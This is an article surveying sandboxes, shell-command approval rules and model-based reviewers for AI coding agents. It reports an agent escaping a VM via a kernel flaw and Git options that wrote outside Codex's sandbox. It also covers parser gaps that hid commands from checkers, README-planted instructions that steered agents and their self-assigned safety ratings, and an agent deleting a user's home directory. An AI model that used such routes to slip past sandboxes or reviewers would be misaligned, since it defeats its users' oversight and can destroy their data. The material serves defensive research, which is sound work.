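Virtual machines can fail too. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had used a Linux privilege-escalation flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a local virtual machine and into the Mac hosting it. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in mid-June.

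*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for macOS that is meant to be convenient enough for everyday use. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a new microVM, mounts the folder with write access and opens a shell with Claude Code already installed. The agent can request files from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves or refuses the request outside the microVM.

A proxy on the Mac adds the Claude credentials to requests, so they don't stay inside the microVM. If the user logs in from inside the microVM, SideKernel moves the new credentials to the Mac's keychain and deletes the copy. A switch can block all outside network traffic except to Anthropic's API, and the user must approve turning the traffic back on. Each session starts a fresh microVM, but users can save installed packages and settings for later sessions.

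Some of these conveniences create risks, which Prasakis lists. The agent can destroy anything in the mounted folder. SideKernel also automatically forwards network ports from the microVM to the Mac. This lets a developer open a test website without any setup, but a malicious agent can offer a harmful service in the same way.

Prasakis didn't measure how much SideKernel slows down a task or how much memory it uses. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model, but it gives no figures either. In a small survey Prasakis ran of 33 current and former sandbox users, 4 complained of slowness, while 8 complained of having to set everything up from scratch and 8 of network trouble.

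Prasakis tested whether five sandboxes had built-in support for 23 tasks, such as sharing files, forwarding ports and keeping packages between sessions. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each supported 19, and the other three supported 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and none of the tests tried to break out of a sandbox. The argument for SideKernel's security is based on its microVM design, and nobody has formally reviewed the implementation.

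SideKernel has other limits. It supports only Claude Code, can't allow individual websites while blocking the rest, and keeps no log of what the agent contacts. It runs Linux, so it is unsuitable for testing native Mac apps. Docker Sandboxes is more practical for someone using Codex, Gemini CLI or OpenCode on a Mac, because it supports all three and lets users control access site by site.

### Tools that run commands directly

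OpenCode, Aider, Cline, Roo Code, Mistral Vibe and Pi have no built-in operating-system sandbox. They run the model's commands as ordinary processes with the user's rights. Most of them check some commands or ask the user about them first, as the next section describes.

OpenCode's code uses the word "sandbox" for a Git worktree, a second working copy of the same repository. Mistral Vibe also offers worktrees. A worktree keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's current branch, but a command run in it can still delete the home directory. OpenCode also takes snapshots of the project as the agent works, so users can undo changes to the project, but the snapshots don't cover files outside it.

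Barbaste and colleagues found that a built-in sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but a project's size doesn't explain whether it has one. OpenCode and Hermes are among the largest systems in the study, but their developers chose to put their effort into other work, and neither system has its own operating-system sandbox.

### Pi's argument against a built-in sandbox

Pi's developers explained their choice in their security documentation from July, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary" (quoted by Barbaste and colleagues). A harness's checks on its own tools don't cover what a build script does, and a user who trusts those checks may open a hostile repository on the host instead of in a container.

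Pi's current security guide no longer contains that sentence, but it takes a similar position. Pi runs with the user's permissions and doesn't ask before every tool call. The guide tells users to treat generated commands as untrusted and says the strongest practical option is usually to run the whole program in a container, virtual machine or sandbox. It also recommends partial measures, such as backups and narrow credentials, which it says reduce exposure but don't replace isolation.

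Developers of other partial sandboxes try to prevent misunderstanding by stating exactly what their tools protect. The *Security Model* for jai, a Stanford tool described as a "casual sandbox", distinguishes between preventing a command from changing files and preventing it from reading them. Casual mode mainly prevents changes outside the project, while strict mode does both. Hermetic's *Threat Model* goes further and states that Hermetic, a small sandbox for Python programs, is not a security boundary. It recommends Hermetic for language models that behave badly without being malicious.

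The model's own failures contributed to far more of Zhong and colleagues' filesystem reports than prompt injection did. Even a sandbox that a determined attacker could escape can keep a badly written deletion command from reaching the home directory.

A container can also be awkward when the project itself needs Docker or other services on the host, as ptgamr explains in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*. Giving the container access to Docker's service would undo much of the isolation. Instead of using a container, ptgamr combined permission checks with a sandbox on the host.

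Many users skip isolation when it is optional. In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 were using a separate isolation environment, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one, including 21 who had never considered it. The sample was small and a third of respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real rate of use to be lower.

The survey also contains some evidence for Pi's argument. Seven of the 35 respondents said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough. Most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user turns it on, so some of the seven may have been relying on a sandbox that was off.

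Pi's argument holds against checks inside the harness, but it is weaker against limits that the kernel enforces. Codex's sandbox lets commands read SSH keys, but it stops any program they start from writing to most of the home directory. A container with a writable project folder and an API key inside also gives only partial protection. Pi would protect more users by turning on an imperfect operating-system sandbox by default, and clearly explaining what it leaves open, than by giving advice that many won't follow.

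### A mistaken deletion and a stolen key in four setups

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts an accident that a Reddit user reported in December 2025. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and the agent ran a command to delete three project folders and the user's home directory. Docker has an interest in telling such stories because it sells sandboxes, but Zhong and colleagues collected similar ones.

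Suppose the project is inside the user's home directory and the same command runs in four setups. Another command then tries to read the user's SSH key. The operating-system sandbox is Codex's default workspace-write mode. The container and the virtual machine each mount the project with write access, at a path outside their own home directory. They mount no other host folders and have open network access.

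| Setup | Deleting three project folders and the home directory | Reading the SSH key |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Destroys everything in the home directory, including the project and its Git history | Succeeds, and the command can send the key anywhere |
| Operating-system sandbox | Destroys the project's files, but `.git` and the rest of the home directory survive | Succeeds, but the command can't send the key over the network |
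| Container | Destroys the three folders and the container's own home directory | Fails because the key isn't there |
| Virtual machine | Destroys the three folders and the virtual machine's own home directory | Fails because the key isn't there |

Under Codex, the command deletes the project's working files because they are writable and sit inside the home directory. The read-only `.git` folder preserves committed work, but uncommitted changes are lost. The container protects the project here only because the project is mounted outside the home directory. If the mistaken command had named the project folder itself, the container would have let it erase everything in that folder, including the Git history on the host, which Codex would have protected.

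The result also depends on where the secret is stored. In all four setups, a command could read an API key in the project's `.env` file, and only Codex's sandbox would stop the command from sending the key directly over the network. Mounting the whole home directory in the container would expose the SSH key and the user's other files again.

The virtual machine does no better than the container because neither command attacks the kernel. The virtual machine's extra protection matters when the code may be hostile, for example when an agent builds and tests a stranger's pull request.

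## Approval modes and rules for shell commands

Approval rules determine whether a command runs, and a container or virtual machine limits the damage it can do. When a tool without a sandbox, such as OpenCode or Cline, runs directly on a developer's machine, these rules and the developer's judgement are the main protection for everything else on that machine.

### From a line of text to a decision

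The model can propose several shell commands in one line. For example, `git status && git push` shows the state of a project and then, if that succeeds, uploads its commits. If the harness compared only the start of the line with its rules, permission for the first command would also cover the second. The harness therefore parses the line, splits it into individual commands and checks each one. Barbaste and colleagues call this syntax-aware command permissioning and list it as a recurring design pattern.

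The parsers vary in quality. Five of the eight agents that Li tested in November (Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Qwen Code and Mistral Vibe) used tree-sitter, an open-source library for parsing code. Roo Code used a library that splits a line into words, Cline used text patterns, and Continue used its own parser.

The harness then looks for rules that match each command. A rule can allow the command, refuse it or escalate it to the user. If several rules match the same command, Codex applies the strictest, OpenCode applies the last one in the list, and Gemini CLI applies the one with the highest priority. If a line contains several commands, Codex and OpenCode apply the strictest result to the whole line.

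Some lines are too complicated to split reliably. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line also writes to a file or contains a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats it as one large Bash command, so a rule for `git status` doesn't match it. In October, OpenCode's documentation listed tree-sitter as the default and OpenCode's own scanner as experimental. By late November, *Permissions* described that scanner as standard. If the scanner can't safely analyse a command, it returns an error and the command doesn't run.

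After the harness approves a line, it passes the original text to a system shell such as Bash. All eight agents in Li's study did this. Bash parses the text again by its own rules, and if its parse differs from the harness's, Bash may run something the harness did not approve.

### Two Git commands in Codex and OpenCode

Suppose a developer wants `git status` to run freely but wants to confirm every `git push`. In Codex, the developer can write two rules in Starlark, a language that resembles Python but can't touch the filesystem:

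```
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "status"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
```

Codex treats `git status --short` as a list of three words and compares it with each pattern from the left. The first two words match the first rule, so the command runs without a prompt. `git push origin main` matches the second rule, so Codex prompts the user for approval. If the model proposes `git status && git push`, Codex splits the line into two commands. The first matches "allow" and the second matches "prompt", so Codex prompts the user before running the line.

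The words must match in order with nothing between them. For example, OpenAI says a rule for the GitHub command `gh pr view` doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. A missed match is harmless for an allow rule, since Codex then handles the command as if the rule didn't exist. It matters more for a rule meant to stop something, because a differently worded command can get past it. A developer who must prevent pushes is better off relying on the sandbox's network block.

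An "allow" rule skips the prompt and also makes the command run outside the sandbox. In workspace-write mode, Codex already runs `git status` inside the sandbox without asking, so an "allow" rule for it gains the developer almost nothing and removes a layer of protection. `git push` needs the network, so without a rule it fails in the sandbox, and Codex can then ask to run it outside.

When a user tells Codex to stop asking about a command, Codex adds an allow rule to the user's personal rules file, and the rule applies to later sessions and other projects. Codex may also suggest a prefix to allow, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. Codex loads rules from a project's own `.codex` folder only after the user has trusted the project.

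OpenCode's base policy, by contrast, allows every action except reading `.env` files, which triggers a prompt. Both Git commands, including the push, therefore run without asking. The policy's first rule matches every action, so OpenCode never reaches its documented fallback of asking when no rule matches.

A developer who wants OpenCode to ask before running any shell command has to add a rule for it. If the model then proposes `git status --short`, OpenCode offers to allow it once, allow it always or reject it. Choosing "always" saves a rule, such as `git status *`, that covers later `git status` commands with or without options. OpenCode still prompts for `git push`. If the developer has also added a rule that denies pushes, no saved approval can override it, and OpenCode refuses `git status && git push` as a whole.

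OpenCode stores these approvals permanently for the project. An older version of the documentation described them as lasting only for the current session, so a hasty approval now has effects for longer. The saved pattern can also be much broader than the action shown on the screen. Each tool has its own proposed pattern, and for some tools it is `*`, which covers everything the tool can do. Users can review saved approvals and remove those they no longer need.

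OpenCode applies the last rule that matches a command, so a general "ask" rule has to come before its exceptions. If a developer adds it at the end of the list, it overrides every earlier exception, including the ban on pushes, and OpenCode asks for approval instead.

### Modes and defaults

Approval modes apply to actions that no specific rule covers. The following table compares what happens in interactive use, when a user is present to answer prompts.

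| Tool | What the user can set | Routine shell command with no rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Approval policy, sandbox mode, prefix rules | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | Four approval modes, rules with priorities | Waits for the user in default mode |
| OpenCode | Ordered rules, for all agents or one | Runs |
| Cline | Plan or Act mode, automatic approval | Waits for the user in Act mode |
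| Roo Code | Lists of allowed and denied prefixes | Waits for the user |
| Mistral Vibe | Lists of allowed and denied prefixes | Waits for the user unless the command is on the allowed list |
| Aider | Nothing stored: a yes/no answer each time | Waits for the user |

Codex's usual policy, `on-request`, prompts the user when a command needs to leave the sandbox or use the network. The `never` policy turns prompts off, and a "granular" policy keeps some categories of prompt and automatically rejects the others. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before calling an MCP tool labelled destructive. The label comes from the tool itself, so a malicious tool can avoid this prompt with a false label.

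Codex used to have a fourth policy, `untrusted`, which ran commands from a built-in list of safe ones and asked about everything else. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed both the policy and the list in version 0.149.0, released on August 20. If a configuration file still selects the policy, Codex stops with an error. In projects the user has marked as untrusted, Codex now asks about every command that no rule allows.

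Crosley points out that no setting directly replaces a writable workspace with a prompt before each risky command, so developers who want this must write their own "prompt" rules. The sandbox partly makes up for the loss, but users who combined `untrusted` with full access lose more. With full access, commands have no sandbox to leave, so little triggers a prompt under `on-request` apart from rules, MCP tools and skills.

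Gemini CLI has four modes. Plan mode is for reading and planning. Default mode asks before edits and shell commands, auto-edit mode approves edits automatically but still asks about commands, and YOLO mode approves everything. Auto-edit is a reasonable compromise in a project under version control, where a developer can review and undo edits afterwards, whereas a shell command can have effects that Git doesn't record.

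OpenCode and Cline also separate planning from acting, but their planning modes don't offer the same protection. Cline's Plan mode has a guard meant to block commands that change things. OpenCode's plan agent can't use its editing tools outside its own plan folder, but it inherits the base policy's permission to run any shell command, including one that edits files. An OpenCode user who wants planning to be read-only also needs a rule for the shell.

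OpenCode has also become more permissive outside the project. It used to ask by default before the agent used a folder elsewhere on the disk, but its default now lets file tools read and edit such folders without a prompt. Users can restore the prompt by adding one rule, which is worth doing because many of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected reached beyond the project folder.

Aider's prompt, the simplest of these designs, shows the command and waits for a yes or no. It has no stored rules that could match a command the user didn't foresee, but the user has to read every prompt.

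### Why a command's name doesn't settle what it does

Most allow rules treat some programs as harmless, but many programs that normally just display information also have options that write files or start other programs. The effect of other commands depends on the project. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's package file defines. The current folder, environment variables and configuration files can also change what a command does. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy should be based on the exact invocation, including its arguments, configuration and possible side effects.

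Codex's built-in list of safe commands included several Git subcommands for viewing a project's history, but Codex checked only their names. Some options of these subcommands write files or start external programs. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes how an attacker who steered the agent could have it write to arbitrary files without approval and outside the sandbox. Those files included Git's configuration, so the attacker's code could run the next time the user ran an ordinary Git command.

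OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. According to the software-security company Mend.io's entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026), after the fix Codex inspected Git's arguments and configuration overrides and asked for approval unless the whole invocation was read-only. The entry dates from February, and the flaw still had no CVE number when the entry was updated in July, so a company that tracks only CVEs would have missed it.

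Inspecting arguments is an improvement, but someone has to know every option of every program on the list. OpenAI later dropped the list, which shifted that work from Codex to users who write their own allow rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises them to prefer precise prefixes such as `cargo test` to broad ones such as `python`, which would allow any program written in Python.

Even a precise rule can fail if the agent misparses the command. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (September 2026) describes a flaw that led Codex to classify some dangerous PowerShell commands as safe because its parser interpreted them differently from PowerShell. The entry lists Codex CLI on Windows, macOS and Linux as affected, along with the desktop app.

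### ParseGap's comparison of approval and execution

Li built ParseGap to find such differences systematically. It gives the same command to a vendor's unmodified checker and to Bash 5.2 in a container with no network access. It then records which programs Bash started and which files changed, inside and outside the workspace. ParseGap counts a violation if the checker allowed a command whose effects broke the policy.

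Most tests used a read-only reference policy, which let commands inspect the project but not make lasting changes or start programs outside an approved list. Li expressed this policy in each vendor's rule format as closely as the format allowed. Li also ran every attack in Bash first and kept only the 4,174 that had a forbidden effect, because malformed commands that do nothing would have distorted the results.

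Li traced the violations to 17 root causes:

| Type of cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker and Bash parse the command differently | 7 |
| A utility's arguments, an environment variable or a redirection has an effect the checker misses | 5 |
| The sandbox or the classifier of dangerous commands fails to apply | 2 |
| One permission setting wrongly overrides another | 1 |
| A mode without a user present is permissive by default | 2 |

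Execution can differ from what was approved in three places: parsing, the utility's arguments and confinement. One parsing defect, in a library that two of the agents share, hid a second command from both checkers. Deny rules apply only to commands the parser finds, so even an explicit rule against the hidden command had no effect.

Every agent failed to block some commands with unsafe arguments. Li assembled 55 cases from the manuals of ordinary utilities, all using programs that the read-only policy allowed by name. Each agent's checker parsed these commands correctly but still allowed between 9 and 47 of them. One agent with hand-written checks for individual programs allowed 20. OpenAI fixed the same class of flaw in Codex 0.95.0, and better parsing wouldn't prevent it.

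Confinement fails in Codex because commands that match an allow rule run outside the sandbox, even in read-only mode. The read-only sandbox stopped all 55 cases on its own, but after Li added allow rules for the inspection programs, 39 of the cases matched and would have run without the sandbox. Live sessions confirmed that Codex didn't start the sandbox for commands the rules allowed.

OpenAI did this on purpose, though Li counts it as a defect. Codex's *Commit graph* records a change of November 21, 2025, that lets commands approved by the rules bypass the sandbox, and OpenAI documents this behavior. OpenAI's own engineers depend on it; *Running Codex safely* describes the company allowing common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval. The design makes sense for a command such as `gh pr view`, which needs the network, but much less for a user who chooses read-only mode and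 then allows a few inspection commands, expecting them to stay read-only. Until Codex's rules include a decision that skips the prompt but keeps the sandbox, it's safer not to add allow rules for commands that already work in the sandbox.

To test whether the gaps mattered in practice, Li had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, operate all eight agents. The vendors' checks prevented very few forbidden effects, which occurred with every combination of agent and model. In 14 of the 16 combinations, they occurred despite rules that should have prevented them. In trials with such rules, the models produced the forbidden effect 32 of 33 times with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 times with DeepSeek's model. Counting the permissive modes as well, DeepSeek's model failed to produce the effect in 12 trials, and in nine of those it had declined to run any command.

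Most of these trials asked the model directly to run the test command, so they measure the checks, not the likelihood of an attack. In a smaller set, Li hid the instructions in a project's README and tried them on two agents. GPT-5.6 Luna carried them out in all 9 trials and DeepSeek's model in 3 of 9.

Li reported the new defects privately on November 22 under a 90-day disclosure window that ends on February 20, 2027. Li is withholding the exact commands while vendors work on patches. Roo Code and Continue were already archived, so fixes for them are unlikely. OpenCode's new scanner replaces the parser that Li tested and may change the parsing results, but it can't fix the problem with arguments.

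### The cost of strictness

A checker could avoid all these errors by asking about every command. To measure how often checkers ask unnecessarily, Li also tested 500 ordinary commands, of which 184 only read and 316 do more. Under the read-only policy, an ideal checker would allow all 184 read-only commands and none of the others.

| Tool | Read-only commands escalated, of 184 | Other commands wrongly allowed, of 316 |
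|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 1.6% | 53 |
| OpenCode | 2.2% | 48 |
| Roo Code | 2.2% | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.8% | 39 |
| Continue | 16.3% | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 26.1% | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 31.0% | 2 |

Cline isn't in the table because its checker couldn't express the same policy.

The two strictest tools made the fewest mistakes, but strictness doesn't fully explain the differences between tools. Roo Code escalated as rarely as OpenCode but wrongly allowed only a quarter as many commands. Continue did worse than Roo Code on both measures.

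Codex's 31% is somewhat inflated because 23 of the 184 commands were script fragments or used options that don't exist on Linux. Without them, Codex escalated 23%. Codex doesn't split lines that contain variables, wildcards or redirections, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Li found a similar pattern when replaying recorded sessions of real agents from a standard coding benchmark, where Codex's rules allowed 73% of the read-only steps.

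These figures cover the rules alone. In Codex's default mode, a command that no rule matches normally runs inside the sandbox, so the user sees far fewer prompts than 31% suggests. Mistral Vibe has no sandbox, so it has to prompt the user whenever it can't classify a command as safe, and people who see the same harmless prompt all day tend to stop reading it. A sandbox therefore lets a harness have strict rules without prompting the user so often.

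A checker can also score well on ordinary commands and still fail against an attack. Codex's rules wrongly allowed only 2 of the 316 ordinary commands, but 39 of the 55 commands chosen to exploit a utility's arguments.

### ShellPlan

Li's proposed defence, ShellPlan, avoids the second reading. It translates the command once into a structured plan, checks the plan and then starts the listed programs directly, without passing the text to Bash. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash's language and escalates anything else.

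If the model proposes `git status && git push`, the plan contains two commands joined by "and then". A read-only policy doesn't allow the push, so ShellPlan escalates the line and runs neither command. If the model proposes `git status` alone, ShellPlan first compares the repository's Git settings with a list of harmless ones, because some settings make Git start other programs. ShellPlan then starts Git itself.

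ShellPlan checks arguments against a list of safe options rather than dangerous ones. For each of 20 core utilities, it specifies which options are allowed and, where it matters, how many files the command may name. ShellPlan checks the arguments before it starts and again after it fills in variables and wildcards, which can change them. An option missing from the specification leads to an unnecessary prompt rather than a security hole. ShellPlan also never changes the sandbox, so approving a command can't remove its confinement.

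Li proves two properties of this design. The first is called single interpretation. If ShellPlan can't translate a command or the policy doesn't permit it, none of the command runs. If ShellPlan permits the command, it starts only programs in the checked plan and a few fixed read-only checks, and no part of the command's text reaches a shell.

The second property, effect containment, limits approved plans in which every program has a specification. Such a plan can write only to permitted output files, apart from routine updates to Git's index and temporary files used for sorting. It can start only the programs in the plan, ShellPlan's own checks, and helpers that the user's trusted configuration calls for.

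The proof of effect containment assumes that the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the workspace. The user's environment variables, the configuration elsewhere on the machine and the installed programs must be trustworthy. The proof also assumes that the utilities behave as their specifications describe. Li tested this by checking how 1,213 options take their arguments and found no mismatches. In 765 runs with permitted Git settings, Git started no unexpected programs.

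In the main experiment, ten models each attempted 9 tasks containing an attack and 10 benign tasks, under four conditions. No user was present to approve escalated commands, so these failed and the model had to find another way.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 90 | Benign tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
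| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

ShellPlan also allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases under read-only policies. Stealthier attacks succeeded in none of 250 separate runs, compared with 146 of 250 without a defence. On the 500 ordinary commands, ShellPlan escalated 10.3% of the read-only ones and wrongly allowed none of the rest, so it was more accurate and less intrusive than Codex's or Mistral Vibe's rules.

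The drop from 93 to 74 completed tasks came mostly from weaker models. The six frontier models completed all 36 standard development tasks, as they did without a defence, and 56 of their 60 benign tasks overall. The four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18, often because they couldn't rewrite a rejected command in a simpler form. Four of the ten benign tasks were designed to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the benchmark probably overstates how many tasks a strong model would lose.

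ShellPlan allowed 75% of the read-only steps in the benchmark sessions but none of the 108 in sessions recorded with OpenHands, where every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. This gap and the lack of a specification for one common file viewer together caused 90% of the escalations, and both look fixable.

ShellPlan isn't ready for general use. Li has so far tested it alone and plans to release the code after the disclosure window. Two early reviews found 14 security flaws, which shows how hard it is to write such a checker even with a proof. None of the 21 active probes in a third review succeeded, but that review found an unusual case where a command could still write to Git's data when workspace edits were allowed. Li also found two cases where ShellPlan's output differed from Bash's.

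Effect containment also doesn't cover reading, so an approved file viewer could still display an SSH key. It doesn't cover programs without a specification either, such as `make`, `npm` and the Python test runner `pytest`, which run the project's own code. If an agent has to fix a failing test, ShellPlan can ensure that the approved line starts only the test runner, but a sandbox is needed to limit what the test does.

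## Models that judge whether an action is safe

A stored rule applies regardless of what the user asked for. The same command to delete a remote Git branch may be what one developer wanted and a disaster for another. Rules can also be too strict and too lax at once, as Codex's were in Li's tests. Several makers now let a language model decide some approvals, partly for these reasons and partly because users who see many prompts stop reading them.

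### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that people aren't reading them.

An experiment in the later article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

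The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. Developers whose own home directories were at risk might be more careful. That could explain the low overall figure. It wouldn't explain the decline during a session, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Often approving at least one type without close review was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%).

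Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

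In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in reviews of pull requests written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter.

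More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. Each routine prompt leaves the user with less attention for a dangerous one, so the second guard can be less safe even though it looks safer. Even an attentive user can't always judge the action shown in a prompt. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

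Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start a second Codex without a sandbox or prompts.

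### Agents that rate their own commands

The simplest way to add model judgement is to have the model that proposes an action also judge whether it is safe. In Cline, the model fills in a field called `requires_approval` when it proposes a shell command. If the user has turned on automatic approval for safe commands, Cline uses this field to decide which commands count as safe. OpenHands has a similar parameter, `security_risk`, in which the model rates the action it is about to take. The harness then compares the rating with the user's confirmation policy.

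When a model rates the safety of its own action, the rating arrives in the same reply as the action, so it needs no extra model call and can't time out separately. The model also has the full task so far in its context, including the user's request and the contents of each file. But it works toward finishing the task, and an approval prompt is an obstacle to that. Trębacz and colleagues give this conflict as a reason for using a separate reviewer in Codex.

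### Separate reviewers in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI added a reviewer called the Guardian to Codex in March 2026. The source code still uses that name, but the documentation calls it Auto-review. It is off by default, but users can turn it on by setting `approvals_reviewer` to `auto_review`. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) also lists a command-line flag, `--approve-for-me`, added in August. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends starting with the ordinary mode, where the user reviews requests.

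Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise wait for the user, such as running a command outside the sandbox or editing a file beyond the workspace. A separate Codex agent reads a shortened transcript and the exact request, then returns a decision and a reason. It can also inspect files, but OpenAI says it rarely does. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

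Claude Code's auto mode reviews a larger share of the agent's work. The agent can read files, edit the project and take actions permitted by narrow allow rules without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when unsure. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding.

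Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A repository's settings can't turn it on.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | On |
| What the reviewer sees | User messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their output | User messages and tool calls |
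| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way |
| After repeated refusals | The turn ends after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The user takes over after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session; a headless run ends |

A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can use the `/approve` command to authorise one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

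A reviewer can also fail to answer. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes an early version of Codex's reviewer that treated a timeout as a denial. According to OpenAI's later documentation, Codex distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Anthropic's articles on auto mode don't describe what happens when the classifier times out.

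Hermes also has an optional reviewer separate from the acting model.

Of the two main designs, Codex's auto-review protects better against the compromised dependency from the earlier example, whose script steals an SSH key during a test, but only because Codex also uses a sandbox. The test command can run in the sandbox, so Codex doesn't send it to the reviewer, and the script has no network connection there. Claude Code's classifier checks the command, but it looks like an ordinary test run, and the classifier isn't given the dependency's code. If the classifier approves the command and the user hasn't turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the script can read the key and send it away.

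That advantage disappears when an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox, because the command also skips the reviewer. OpenAI warns that broad rules can remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules it recognises as broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

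### Content that steers both the agent and its judge

The main objection to using models as judges is that hidden instructions that can make a model run a command can probably also make it rate the command as safe. This applies most directly when the agent rates its own commands. The security company Mindgard documented the problem in Cline in 2025. Content that steered Cline's model could also make it mark a command as not needing approval, which removed the approval prompt that should have stopped the attack.

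A separate reviewer helps only if the attacker's text doesn't reach it too. Claude Code's classifier never receives tool output, which is where most injected instructions enter a session. If a file tells the agent to send the project's `.env` file to a website for "validation", the classifier receives only the user's request and the attempt to upload secrets, and it can block the upload on that basis alone. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a misled agent's reasoning can't influence its decision.

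Hiding this text can remove evidence the classifier needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented its number. Anthropic accepts this limitation. In its tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it saw the full transcript.

Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a task, create another way around the separation. The main agent's instructions look like the user's to a classifier monitoring a subagent. An injection that has already misled the main agent could therefore appear to have the user's authority. Claude Code checks the assignment before starting the subagent and reviews the subagent's actions after it finishes, but it only issues a warning if the final review finds a problem.

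Codex's reviewer sees relevant tool output, which Claude Code's classifier does not. This gives the reviewer more evidence but also lets an attacker's text reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. They also say it can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could make its request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

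Injected text can't persuade a check written in ordinary code. OpenHands can combine the model's risk rating with analyzers that look for dangerous patterns and policy violations, and it uses the most severe result. These analyzers can miss commands for the same reasons as the rules in the previous section, but an attacker has to get the same action past both the analyzers and the model. Claude Code gives the user's "deny" and "ask" rules priority over the classifier, so a developer who never wants an agent to push code doesn't have to rely on the classifier to stop it.

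Users have less control over decisions that only the model makes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making people choose between constant permission prompts and a reviewer they can barely control. OpenAI and Anthropic let users customise the reviewer's policy, but the effect of a policy written in English still depends on how the model interprets it.

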